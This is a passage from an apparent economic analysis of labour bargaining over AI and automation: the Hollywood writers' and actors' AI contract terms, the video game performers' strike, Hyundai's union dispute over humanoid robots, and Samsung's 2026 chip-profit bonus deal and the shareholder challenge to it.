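The previous writers' strike, which lasted 100 days in 2007 and 2008, cost the local economy an estimated $2 billion to $3 billion, HeySoCal reported. The 2023 strikes were longer and involved far more people, so they probably cost more. The writers and studios were arguing over much less money. As negotiations stood on the eve of the strike, the WGA (2023) valued its demands at $429 million a year and the studios' offer at $86 million, a gap of $343 million a year, or about $1 billion over a three-year contract. The studios bore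 only part of the cost of the strikes, since much of it fell on film crews, caterers and other local businesses that had no say in the negotiations.

In August the WGA (2023) calculated that its latest demands would cost Disney $72 million a year, less than 0.1% of the company's revenue. Comparing the cost with revenue makes the demands look a little more affordable than they were, because Disney has to pay for a rise out of what is left after its other costs. Still, the low figure suggests that the studios could afford the demands and were also resisting for other reasons, such as control over how many people they hired.

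AI was one of 15 unresolved items in the WGA's chart. The others included basic pay, residuals from streaming, health contributions and the number of writers on each series. The guild wanted studios to employ at least six writers while developing a series, and up to twelve once they had ordered one. The studios refused to make a counter-offer on staffing. On AI, they offered an annual meeting about technology.

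Later in the strike, the AMPTP said the two sides were close on AI but that the guild was "entrenched" on mandatory staffing. The guild agreed that the studios had moved on AI but said the offer still fell short, according to Audacy's *WGA says latest studio offer still falls short of demands*. The writers would probably have gone on strike in 2023 even without chatbots. They feared losing jobs mainly because streaming companies were making shorter series with fewer writers.

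AI mattered more to the actors, who described it as a threat to their profession, but they too had other large demands. They asked for an 11% pay rise in the first year, and the studios offered 5%. They also wanted a share of streaming revenue, which the studios rejected outright.

### The writers' terms

The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the rules that the guild won in 2023 and kept in 2026:

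- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for writing that earns pay and credit.
- If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI script to work on, it must pay and credit her as the first writer. She also keeps her "separated rights", the further rights that the author of an original script has in the story.
- A company cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the company agrees.
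- A company must tell a writer if any material it gives her came from AI.
- Companies must meet the guild to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it.

The guild had originally demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts at all. The final terms do not stop a studio from generating a script, but they remove most of the saving if the studio then needs a writer to make it usable. In the task model's terms, the machine may do part of the task, but the studio pays as though a person had done all of it.

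The rule works best for screenwriters, who earn a fee for each draft. A screenwriter who uses AI with the studio's permission and finishes in half the time keeps the whole fee, so the gain goes to her. Many television writers earn a weekly wage instead, and for them faster work can mean fewer paid weeks. The AI rules don't address that problem, but requiring studios to employ a minimum number of writers does, which is one reason the fight over staffing mattered so much.

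### Consent and payment for digital copies

The actors' 2023 contract covers digital replicas, which are copies of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that a producer needs the performer's consent both to make a replica and to use it in scenes the performer did not act. The producer must describe the intended use in reasonable detail, and the performer must sign or initial that part of the contract separately. Consent covers only a specific project, with a narrow exception for series of films such as trilogies. If the performer died without giving consent, the producer must get it from the estate or the union.

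The payment depends on who the performer is and where the copy appears.

| Copy | Where the producer uses it | Minimum payment for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Actor in a speaking or other principal role | Same film | Pay for the days the actor would have worked, plus residuals |
| Actor in a speaking or other principal role | Another film | Negotiable, but at least the daily minimum, plus residuals |
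| Extra | Same film | Nothing beyond the pay for making the copy, unless it plays a principal role |
| Extra | Another film | Negotiable, but at least the extras' daily minimum |
| Actor who took no part in making the copy | A film the actor did not work on | None in 2023; the daily minimum, plus any residuals due, under the 2026 contract |

A producer who replaces three days of an actor's work with a digital copy therefore owes the actor three days' pay. The producer may still save on sets and crew, but usually not on the actor. One exception to the payment rule is an actor whose fee would already have covered the extra days. For example, an actor with a major role in a one-hour programme might work three days and receive nothing more if a copy does the equivalent of another three.

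Producers also do not need consent for ordinary editing, such as changes to make-up, timing or noise, or for some uses that free-speech law protects, such as satire.

Extras earn less from their digital copies than other actors do, but they have something closer to a job guarantee. The contract covers a set number of extras on each production, and producers must hire people for those places.

Performers have the right to refuse a digital copy, but SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) says a producer can turn them down for refusing. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but an extra who needs the day's pay may have no real choice. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) notes that the employer also owns the copy, although the employer cannot use it without consent.

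Much of this opposition has little to do with employment. An actor may object to a digital copy because of what the studio would make it say or do, even if the pay is generous and there is plenty of other work. Dockworkers and weavers did not have this concern.

SAG-AFTRA's board approved the contract by 86% to 14% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023), and the union valued the whole deal at more than $1 billion.

### Training AI on members' work

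Neither union won a ban on training AI with its members' work. The writers had demanded one before their strike, but in the 2023 contract they only kept the right to argue that such training was unlawful or broke their agreement. The Authors Guild, a separate organisation, quotes the contract's statement that the law was uncertain and "each party is reserving all rights".

Under the writers' 2026 contract, published by the WGA, a company must now notify the guild if it licenses scripts for AI training, and must discuss the licence on request, "including remuneration, if any". The clause does not require the company to pay writers anything. It applies only if the company is paid, the buyer is an unaffiliated firm, and the resulting AI system is commercially available to the public, so a studio that trains a model for its own use does not have to notify the guild under this clause. The actors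 accepted almost identical terms.

Writers and studios are partly on the same side over AI training. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so they are often the ones who can sue an AI company for copying them. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven entertainment companies asking them to stop what it called theft by AI companies, and its magazine, Written By, urged studios to "come off the sidelines". In October 2026 the guild joined a brief supporting the *New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. A legal victory for copyright owners would put studios in a stronger position to sell licences, but writers would still have to bargain for a share of the money.

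### The video game strike, 2024 to 2025

AI was much more central to the video game performers' strike. SAG-AFTRA, their union, called it in July 2024 after 18 months of talks, in an announcement titled *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point*. Voice actors feared that publishers would generate new dialogue from their recordings. According to SAG-AFTRA, the employers argued that movement performers, whose motions animate game characters, were not really performers and that their work was "data", which would have left them without the same rights to consent and payment.

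The union let its members work for companies that accepted its terms, much as the Nottingham knitters had spared hosiers who paid the full rate. By September 2024 it had agreements covering 80 games, according to ABC News' *Video game performers reach agreement with 80 video games on AI terms*. Those agreements included rules on AI, which shows that some producers were willing to accept such rules. The large publishers held out until June 2025.

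Members approved the final contract in July by 95.04% to 4.96%. It raised pay by 15.17% immediately and by 3% in each of the next three Novembers, as Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025) reports. Compounded, these raises total nearly 26%.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes the agreement's AI terms. A game publisher that generates dialogue with a copy of an actor's voice pays for each line of about ten words. It must say beforehand whether the copy will talk to players in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will use profanity or racial slurs. Within 90 days of a game's release, the publisher must report which characters used digital copies and how it calculated the pay. For most uses in later games, it cannot obtain consent when it first hires the actor and must ask later.

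This last rule gives actors more bargaining power, since an actor who has finished one job can refuse the next use without losing that job. But the contract doesn't limit how much dialogue a publisher may generate with an actor's agreement. A well-known actor could in principle license their voice for thousands of lines, including parts that other actors would otherwise have played.

### The renewals of 2026

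By 2026 the actors had also begun to worry about synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that resemble no identifiable actor. One of them, the AI "actress" Tilly Norwood, had caused an uproar in Hollywood in 2025. Nobody can give or refuse consent for such a character, so the rules on digital copies do not apply. For synthetic performers, the 2023 contract required only that producers notify the union and bargain with it.

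SAG-AFTRA was expected to demand a "Tilly tax", under which a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios would not consider it, because they had not yet used synthetic performers and did not want contract terms on a hypothetical technology. The article also indicates that the union will have such a payment for commercials.

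The two sides instead reached a tentative deal on 2 May, after talks that began in February, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out its terms. Producers state that they do not intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital copy of a real actor. They must notify the union and bargain on a strict schedule. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages an actor would have earned.

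The contract does not define "significant additional value", so its effect depends on arbitrators. Suppose an actor would have earned $5,000 for a role. A Tilly tax would have cost the producer $5,000 each time it used a synthetic performer instead. If arbitrators awarded three times the wage and ruled against half of all such uses, the average cost would be $7,500, a stronger deterrent than the tax. If they ruled against one use in ten, it would be only $1,500. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that the uncertainty itself would deter companies, as would the month or so the process would take. This is plausible while synthetic performers are a novelty, but less so once a few arbitrators have ruled for producers.

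The 2026 contract also closed several gaps in the rules on digital copies. A copy made from ordinary film footage now has the same protection as one made by scanning the actor. Producers will need consent to use a copy to dub an actor into another language, starting with films and programmes that begin shooting in July 2027. They also may not use a copy during a strike if the actor could have refused to do the work in person. This protects the union's bargaining power, since a strike achieves little if the studio can keep filming with copies of the strikers.

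More than 91% of the SAG-AFTRA members who voted approved the contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, though only about a fifth of members voted. The writers had already ratified theirs in April, by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA (2026) announced.

The writers' main concern in 2026 was health insurance. Under their contract, the companies will contribute an additional $280 million to the guild's health fund. In return, the guild accepted a four-year term, a year longer than usual. The actors' contract also runs for four years, so both unions are bound by these AI terms until 2030 unless the studios agree to reopen them, even though the technology changes every few months.

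### Jobs since the strikes

Hollywood has fewer writing jobs than before, but AI does not seem to be the main reason so far. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the WGA says that "industry contraction" has reduced the number of jobs and does not mention AI as a cause. The guild would have had strong reason to blame AI if it had good evidence. Its page on AI, updated in November 2026, still refers only to "potential implications" for employment. Streaming companies had started to order fewer series as investors pressed them to make a profit, and the strikes themselves stopped production for months.

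A contraction in the industry could hide some of AI's effect on writers' employment. If studios make fewer series, they need fewer writers overall but about the same number per series. AI would be more likely to reduce the number of writers on a series or the weeks they work. Figures on staff sizes would help separate the two causes, although contract minimums would keep some of AI's effect from appearing in them.

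Staffing minimums protect jobs more directly than the AI clauses do. The 2026 contract requires studios to employ two writers during production, besides the showrunner (the writer in charge of the series), on more streaming series than before. This requirement applies whether or not the studio uses AI, and it is the closest thing writers have to the East Coast dockworkers' guarantee of one added job for each semi-automated crane. The closest equivalent for actors is the rule that producers must hire people for the extras' positions the contract covers.

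Payment for digital copies protects actors' income well if studios want to copy them. It does much less for actors nobody hires, or for make-up artists and drivers, who lose a day's work when a copy replaces an actor on set. The rules also leave out older film software, such as computer-generated imagery, no matter how many people it replaces.

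## Hyundai workers and humanoid robots, 2026

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group announced that it would use humanoid robots in its car factories. Its share price rose to a record, and its Korean union said that no robot would enter a workplace without the union's agreement. The dispute lasted until the end of August and included the union's first full-day strike in ten years. The union won higher pay and a promise of consultation, but it did not win the power to block the use of robots.

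### The Atlas plan

The group makes Hyundai and Kia cars and owns Boston Dynamics, the American company that developed the Atlas robot. It showed the production version at a trade fair in Las Vegas and said it aimed to have a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Atlas would start work in 2028 at the group's plant in the US state of Georgia and later spread to its other plants. Its first job would be sequencing, or putting parts in the order the assembly line needs them.

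Shareholders had reason to be pleased, since robots could make cars cheaper to build and would give the group a new product to sell. The group soon became South Korea's third most valuable company. Share prices respond immediately to profits expected years later, so shareholders gained in January from robots that would not be in use for two years.

The union wrote to its members on 22 January that the robots would bring "employment shocks", and it accused Hyundai of wanting to raise profits by cutting staff. It was also angry about the Georgia plant itself, which it said was already taking work from two Korean factories. Hyundai planned to expand the plant's capacity to 500,000 vehicles a year by 2028. A consent clause in the Korean contract would have no force in Georgia, and if it kept robots out of Korea, it might give Hyundai another reason to build cars in America. Ricardo gave a similar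 warning in 1821, when he wrote that capital would go abroad if the state discouraged machinery.

According to The Korea Times (2026), management said the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous tasks that people avoid. Sequencing is repetitive, but it is probably not among the most dangerous jobs in a car plant. Management's argument about competition is stronger. In the first quarter of 2026 Hyundai's sales rose by 3.4%, but American tariffs helped cut its operating profit by 30.8%, and Chinese carmakers were growing fast. If rivals use robots to cut costs and Hyundai doesn't, its Korean workers could lose their jobs anyway. That is a good reason to buy robots, but it leaves open how to divide the savings between workers and shareholders.

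### What a robot costs beside a worker

The Korea Times put the upkeep of a robot such as Atlas at up to 14 million won ($9,500) a year, without saying who made the estimate. Average base pay at Hyundai is 40.45 million won a year, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026), which attacks both the company and the union from the left. The performance pay agreed in August adds four months' base pay and 12.7 million won:

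4 × (40.45m ÷ 12) + 12.7m ≈ 26.2m won.

A worker therefore costs Hyundai at least 66.6 million won a year, before regular bonuses, overtime and insurance. A robot's upkeep is about a fifth of that, excluding its purchase price. The table shows the most Hyundai could pay for a robot that lasts five years and still break even, ignoring interest. That price depends mainly on how much work the robot does.

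| Work one robot does | Pay saved each year | Saving after upkeep | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of one worker's | 33.3m won | 19.3m won | 97m won |
| One worker's | 66.6m won | 52.6m won | 263m won |
| Two workers', one on each shift | 133.3m won | 119.3m won | 596m won |

In the task model, with a labour share of 60%, automation raises the average wage only if the machine does the job for less than about a fifth of what people cost. A robot that replaces one worker would not raise the average wage even if the robot were free, because its upkeep alone costs too much. A robot that covers both shifts would raise it if the robot cost less than about 56 million won. At any price between that and 596 million won, the robot would be profitable for Hyundai but would lower the average wage.

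These figures also don't account for the fact that robots do not strike. The Asia Business Daily's *Will Hyundai Motor’s Labor Union Be Able to Strike*, an opinion column from June, argues that every stoppage gives management another reason to automate, and that by 2036 the union will be unable to halt the production lines. The first claim is plausible, but the second is a very confident prediction, given that Hyundai had not yet decided to buy any humanoids for those factories.

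### What the union asked for

Wage talks began on 6 May, and in June the union made AI a formal item. It asked for joint discussions about job security and insisted that the company not use AI to replace workers. The company replied that South Korea's privacy and AI laws already gave enough protection and that it was too early to predict the effect on jobs, according to Herald Economy's *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*. But privacy laws do not protect jobs, and the claim that it was too early to predict the effect was awkward because the group already planned to deploy more than 25,000 robots across its Hyundai and Kia plants.

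The union also wanted a fixed monthly salary. Hyundai has paid its production workers by the hour for nearly 60 years, with extra for overtime and night shifts, so robots could cut their income even if no one lost a job. A fixed salary would keep their pay the same if robots reduced their hours. The West Coast longshoremen's wage guarantee of 1960 had a similar purpose. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed on 8 July to study a fixed salary.

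The most expensive demand was a performance bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. This came to more than 3 trillion won ($1.94 billion), or about 76 million won for each union member. Expectations were high because the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix had just agreed to record bonuses.

The union also asked Hyundai to negotiate over the rights of workers employed by its subcontractors. The company refused, saying those workers were not a party to the talks. They had no vote on the deal, like the partially registered dockworkers on the West Coast.

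### Sixty hours of strikes

On 24 June, more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026). Partial stoppages began on 13 July, and on 21 August both shifts went on strike for a full eight hours. Each worker was on strike for 60 hours in total, which disrupted production for about 120 hours because the plants run two shifts.

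Hyundai put its lost sales at more than 1 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*. Industry sources put the loss higher, at 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won, The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) reports. The higher estimate works out to about 42 million won a vehicle and about 5% of a normal quarter's sales. Hyundai lost less in profit than in sales, because it does not buy parts for cars it never builds and can make up some of the production later.

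### The August settlement

Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal on 25 August. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai Motor and Union Reach Tentative Wage Agreement After 111 Days* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the union won and gave up.

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| No robots without the union's agreement, and job guarantees | Information and joint discussion |
| 149,600 won a month more base pay | 100,000 won |
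| Performance bonus of 30% of net profit | Four months' base pay, 12.7 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus raised to 800% of monthly pay | Put off to the 2027 talks |
| Retirement at 65 instead of 60 | Only if the law changes |
| Fixed monthly salary | Further discussion in the medium to long term |
| Reinstatement of dismissed members | Refused |
| New hiring | 200 technical workers in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |

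Hyundai also dropped ten legal actions to seize assets over earlier union activity, which together came to 21.17 billion won.

The union got a consultation clause rather than a consent clause, so the decision stays with Hyundai. Reuters, which saw the agreement, reported that the two sides would "discuss matters related to employment" when Hyundai introduces new businesses (AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026)). Hyundai also promised to share information about its plans for new technology and to respond to changes in the industry together with the union. The union accepted a statement that robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, are essential to the company's future. The East Coast dockworkers got considerably more in 2025, when their employers agreed to send disputes over new technology to an arbitrator. Unlike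 those employers, who cannot move the ports, Hyundai can build more of its cars in Georgia.

Members ratified the deal on 31 August by 19,183 votes to 11,914, with 61.55% of the votes cast in favor (Choi, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*). More than a fifth of members did not vote, so only 48% of all members voted for it.

The 500 new jobs are unlikely to enlarge the workforce. They will fill gaps left by retirement and help staff a new plant, according to 이 (2026), in *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의*. The World Socialist Web Site says that Hyundai has cut nearly 10,000 jobs over the past decade. At that rate, 500 hires would replace about six months' losses. Hyundai can therefore keep shrinking its workforce by attrition, as the port employers did after 1960, without breaking the agreement.

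The union valued the whole package at 40.84 million won per member, or about 1.6 trillion won in total. That is a little over half of what the union had demanded in performance bonuses alone. Much of the package is not extra income, because Hyundai workers normally receive performance pay. The strikes added little to base pay. Hyundai had offered an increase of 80,000 won a month and ended up paying 100,000, a difference of 240,000 won a year. The average worker lost about 1.2 million won in base pay during sixty hours on strike, which the extra increase would take almost five years to recover. The strikes may also have raised the bonus, in which case workers would recover their lost pay sooner.

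Kia reached its own tentative deal on the same day, without a strike. 홍 (2026) sets out the terms in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*. The rise in base pay and the total bonuses, 400% plus 12.7 million won, are the same as at Hyundai. Kia workers get 47 shares instead of 15, but a Kia share costs much less. In a separate accord on job security, the company and the union promise to respond jointly to changes in the industry and to try to turn greater competitiveness into secure jobs. The accord gives the union no more of a veto than Hyundai's clause does. Kia's members were due to vote on 28 August, and a September round-up by Financial News (2026) suggests that they approved the deal.

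### What fifteen shares are worth to a worker

The shares could in principle reduce the conflict over robots, because they make every Hyundai worker a part-owner of the company. But fifteen shares for each of 39,638 union members come to about 595,000, or 0.3% of Hyundai's roughly 200 million ordinary shares. Each worker's holding is about one thirteen-millionth of the company.

Suppose that robots raise Hyundai's yearly profit by 1 trillion won and it pays all of this out to ordinary shareholders. Each share would receive 5,000 won, so a worker with 15 shares would get

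15 × 5,000 = 75,000 won a year,

or about $55. This is less than the monthly rise in base pay. To replace base pay of 40.45 million won, a worker who lost her job would need about 8,000 shares. The 15 shares are a welcome bonus, but they give nobody a reason to vote for the robots.

### How far the strike was about robots

Press reports disagree about the cause of the strikes. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) describes a partial strike on 15 July as the first in the car industry worldwide over a humanoid robot. But the stoppages had begun two days earlier, and the national metalworkers' union, which includes the Hyundai union, had announced in June a general strike for 15 July. The Asia Business Daily's column treats the size of the bonuses as the core of the dispute. Money Today's *Performance bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million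 won* (2026) names bonuses, the retirement age and dismissed workers as the key issues and does not mention robots, but the Korea Times counts new technology among the main obstacles to a deal.

The order of events suggests that money mattered more. A week before the first stoppage, the two sides were already close to an accord under which Hyundai would consult the union on AI, batteries and the running of its electric-car plants, according to Edaily's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026). In August the union settled for something very similar, so its strikes seem to have won little or nothing on robots. The union had also held 16 hours of partial strikes in 2025, before the group announced its plan for Atlas. Fear of robots may help explain why the strikes were so much longer in 2026, but the chipmakers' bonuses may also help explain it.

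The bonus was still connected to the robots. No humanoid had a starting date in a Korean plant, and a worker in his late fifties might retire before one arrived, so it made sense to ask for money now. A bonus tied to profit is also a way to claim part of what automation earns. If Hyundai paid 30% of its net profit to union members every year, an extra 1 trillion won of profit would bring each of them about 7.6 million won, a hundred times as much as the 15 shares would. But the bonus would go only to people who still worked there, so a worker who lost her job to a robot would lose it too, though she would keep her shares.

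## Samsung workers and shareholders divide the profits from AI chips, 2026

Samsung Electronics made enormous profits from AI chips, and in May 2026 its chip workers threatened to strike for a larger share. They weren't complaining that AI might replace them. The dispute was almost entirely about money, whereas at Hyundai it was hard to tell how much of the anger was about robots and how much was about bonuses. It nearly led to the largest strike in Samsung's history.

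### Record profits and a rival's bonuses

AI data centres need large amounts of memory, and only Samsung, its Korean rival SK hynix and the American firm Micron make the fastest kind. Samsung's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was 57.2 trillion won, more than eight and a half times the figure a year earlier and more than it earned in all of 2025, according to Liu and Seo in *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*.

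Samsung capped bonuses at half of a worker's annual pay, so most of the new profit could not go to staff. SK hynix had removed its own cap in September 2025. It agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into a bonus pool every year for ten years, paying 80% of each year's bonus at once and the rest over the next two years.

Gioino (2026) reports in *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants* that SK hynix paid its workers an average of about $95,000 each in February 2026. Forecasts for 2026 implied far larger bonuses. Liu and Seo give 700 million won (about $465,000) as the average bonus for 2025, but paying that to 35,000 workers would require an operating profit of 245 trillion won. Their figure therefore fits the forecasts for 2026 rather than the February payment.

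Samsung's union said that engineers were leaving for better pay. Its chairman, Choi Seung-ho, said about 200 had gone to SK hynix in four months. At that rate Samsung would lose less than 1% of its 78,000 chip workers in a year, although a few of those who left may have been difficult to replace. The comparison with pay at SK hynix probably angered people more than the departures did.

### The demand and the planned strike

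The union first asked for 10% of operating profit, the same as at SK hynix. After the first-quarter results, it raised its demand to 15%, with no cap. Brokers expected Samsung to earn about 300 trillion won in 2026, which would have made the bonus pool 45 trillion won, according to The Investor. By the union's figures, workers in the memory business would have received an average of 620 million won before tax. Management offered about 13%, but only for 2026.

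More than 48,000 workers, nearly 40% of Samsung's Korean staff, planned to strike for 18 days from 21 May. Like the dockworkers, they could do a lot of damage by stopping work, because customers were desperate for memory chips and a factory that halts mid-production has to scrap silicon wafers worth $20,000 each. During a one-day walkout in April, memory output reportedly fell by 18% on the affected shift, and output of chips made to other companies' designs fell by 58%.

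Industry estimates of the cost of the full 18-day strike ran from 30 trillion to 100 trillion won. These look high, because Samsung earned only about 11 trillion won every 18 days in the first quarter, though slow restarts and lost customers could account for some of the difference. JPMorgan expected a little over 4 trillion won in lost sales. It thought meeting the union's demands would cost more, at 7 to 12% of the year's operating profit, or 21 to 36 trillion won if that profit is 300 trillion. Gioino puts the combined cost at 2.1 to 3.5 trillion won, which seems to be too low by a factor of ten.

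Choi had warned on YouTube that the union would keep a list of workers who refused to strike, and that they would be the first to be reassigned or dismissed. In April, lists of non-members' names and staff numbers spread through company chat groups, and Samsung filed a criminal complaint.

### The agreement of May 2026

The two sides reached a deal on 20 May, about half an hour before the strike was due to begin, with the labour minister as mediator. Members approved it a week later. Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung shareholders vow legal action over tentative union deal* and 전 (2026), in *성과급이냐 사실상 배당이냐...삼성·SK 보상안 소송전 간다*, give the main terms:

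- Each year 10.5% of the chip division's "business performance", roughly its operating profit, goes into a special bonus pool with no cap. An existing bonus adds about 1.5%.
- The whole division shares 40% of the pool, and the other 60% depends on the results of each business within it.
- The special bonus runs for ten years, but the division must earn more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and more than 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035.
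- Samsung pays the special bonus in its own shares, after tax. Workers can sell a third of them at once, a third after one year and a third after two.

The total of about 12% was slightly less than the 13% that management had offered for one year, so the union mainly gained a longer commitment. The profit targets weaken that commitment. The table shows the average special bonus before tax for 78,000 workers.

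| Chip division's profit in a year | Average bonus, 2026–2028 | Average bonus, 2029–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 trillion won | 0 | 0 |
| 150 trillion won | 0 | 202m won |
| 210 trillion won | 283m won | 283m won |
| 285 trillion won | 384m won | 384m won |

A small change in profit around the target makes a huge difference. If the division earns just under 200 trillion won in 2027, the owners keep all of it. If it earns just over, 21 trillion goes to the workers, and the owners are worse off until profit reaches

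200 ÷ (1 − 0.105) ≈ 223 trillion won.

In a year when results are close to the performance target, managers could save shareholders a lot of money by bringing some costs forward. The agreement lets the union help set the performance criteria, and this could be one of the agreement's most valuable terms.

Nam (2026) reports in *Samsung Electronics' Q3 dividend jumps 12-fold, investors remain disappointed* that Samsung earned 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter alone, 106.5 trillion of it from chips. That means 2026 will not be a borderline year.

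### The bonus pool beside other spending

The Investor pointed out in April that the union's demand was larger than Samsung's 2025 research budget and four times its dividends for that year, when profits were much lower. The table adds Samsung's plans for 2026. The row for the agreed bonus assumes that chips bring in 95% of a 300 trillion won profit.

| Item | Trillion won |
|---|---|
| Bonuses the union demanded (15% of 300 trillion) | 45 |
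| Special bonus agreed (10.5% of 285 trillion) | 30 |
| Research and development, 2025 | 37.7 |
| Dividends, 2025 | 11.1 |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | 84.4 |
| Dividends and share buybacks planned for 2026 | 90–110 |

On these figures, shareholders will receive at least three times the amount in the special bonus pool. But the chip division's third-quarter profit alone adds 11.2 trillion won to the pool, about as much as Samsung paid in dividends for all of 2025.

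Shareholders do not bear the full cost of the bonuses, because bonuses reduce taxable profit. If tax takes about a fifth, as Gioino's forecasts for the two chipmakers imply, a pool of 30 trillion won costs shareholders 24 trillion. The bonuses do not seem to have reduced investment so far, since Samsung plans to spend 84.4 trillion won on factories and equipment in the same year. That could change if memory prices fall while profits stay just above the targets.

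Samsung's shares rose by 8.2% the day after the deal. The company was worth roughly 1,500 trillion won, so the rise added about 120 trillion, equal to four years of special bonuses. But investors were comparing the deal with an 18-day strike rather than with paying no bonus.

### The shareholders' case

The day after the deal, a group of small shareholders called the Korea Shareholder Action Headquarters rallied against it near the home of Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong. The group's head, Min Kyung-kwon, argues that a fixed share of profit is effectively a dividend. Article 462 of South Korea's Commercial Act sets out how a company may distribute profit, and the group holds that only a shareholders' meeting can approve such a payment. It calls the deal a "de facto illegal dividend" that favours one group over the owners, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Performance Bonuses Without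 Shareholder Approval Are Unlawful Dividends*.

The group also objects that the formula gives workers a percentage of operating profit, before Samsung has paid tax, decided how much to invest and worked out what is left for shareholders. The group told The Investor that directors who carry out the deal may therefore be breaching their duties of loyalty and care. It says it does not oppose bonuses themselves, but wants shareholders to vote on their size, form and duration.

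The legal argument reflects a complaint about risk, that workers share in the profits of good years but pay nothing back in bad ones. Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won in 2023, and the company kept investing, which is partly why it had chips to sell in 2026. Sharing only in the good years raises workers' share of profit over time, though not by much unless the losses are very large. If the division earns 285 trillion won one year and loses 15 trillion the next, a bonus of 30 trillion is 11% of the two years' combined profit. If it instead loses 100 trillion in the second year, the bonus is 16%. Workers also carry some of the risk, since Samsung paid no performance bonuses in 2024 after the losses in chips.

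### The reply, and the vote shareholders already have

In The Asia Business Daily's *Legal Review of Samsung Performance Bonus Dispute*, Seong Moon, a corporate lawyer at the law firm Yulchon, calls the claim unreasonable because bonuses are a labour cost, which a company deducts before calculating operating profit, while dividends come out of after-tax profit. The 10.5% is only a way of calculating that cost. Ordinary employees' pay doesn't need a vote by shareholders or even by the board.

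Moon is probably right about the accounts, but a won that goes to workers cannot go to owners, whatever the company calls it. The same is true of wages, however, and few people think shareholders should vote on every pay rise, so Min needs a reason to treat this bonus differently from ordinary pay. *삼성전자 성과급 합의 무효 넘어 '부존재' 다툰다* (김, 2026) describes the new argument he had by October. The Supreme Court has held that bonuses tied to a whole company's operating profit are not wages. Min argues that a union and an employer therefore cannot create them through a collective agreement, and that this agreement does not legally exist.

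In guidelines issued on 3 September, the labour ministry said that employers need not bargain over a demand for a fixed share of profit, and unions may not strike for one, because profits also pay for investment and affect shareholders. Workers may still strike for a bonus defined as a percentage of their salary. *'N% 성과급'에 선 그은 정부…노동계·경제계 모두 반발* (박, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Trade Unions called this distinction arbitrary. A union could easily get round it by asking for the same money as a multiple of base pay.

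The guidelines also allow the two sides to agree on profit-sharing voluntarily. People can make a contract about something they could not have been forced to discuss, so there is no obvious contradiction here, though Min sees one. He could argue more convincingly that Samsung's consent was not entirely free, because it signed half an hour before a strike. That argument would not help him against SK hynix. His group accuses that company's chief executive of breaching his duty on the grounds that he agreed to share profits when there was no threat of a strike.

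The shareholders may already have much of what they are asking for. South Korea's revised Commercial Act requires a company to get shareholders' approval every year before it gives employees its own shares. Cash bonuses would need no vote, but the Samsung agreement specifies shares, so a shareholders' meeting in 2027 will probably decide whether workers receive the first payment, according to 메트로신문's *삼성전자 'N% 성과급', 내년 주총서 운명 갈린다…부결 땐 직원 빈손될 수도* (2026). If shareholders refuse, the workers get no shares, and the two sides would presumably have to negotiate again.

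A refusal seems unlikely unless big investors turn against the deal. Foreign investors hold about 47% of Samsung and the National Pension Service about 7%. Act, a platform for small investors, had signed up 14,721 Samsung shareholders by June, but together they owned less than 0.1% of the company. They would need 3%, or 1.5% held for six months, to call a special meeting.

The courts have not yet ruled on the shareholders' claims. Min's group announced a lawsuit in May and again in June. In July it filed criminal complaints against the heads of both chipmakers, and against the labour minister for allegedly forcing the deal on Samsung (Lee, 2026, *Shareholder group files criminal complaints over Samsung, SK hynix bonus deals*). At the end of October, Min was planning to sue Samsung and two of its unions in November as an individual shareholder. A court would first have to decide whether one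 shareholder has enough at stake to bring such a case.

### Half a billion won or six million

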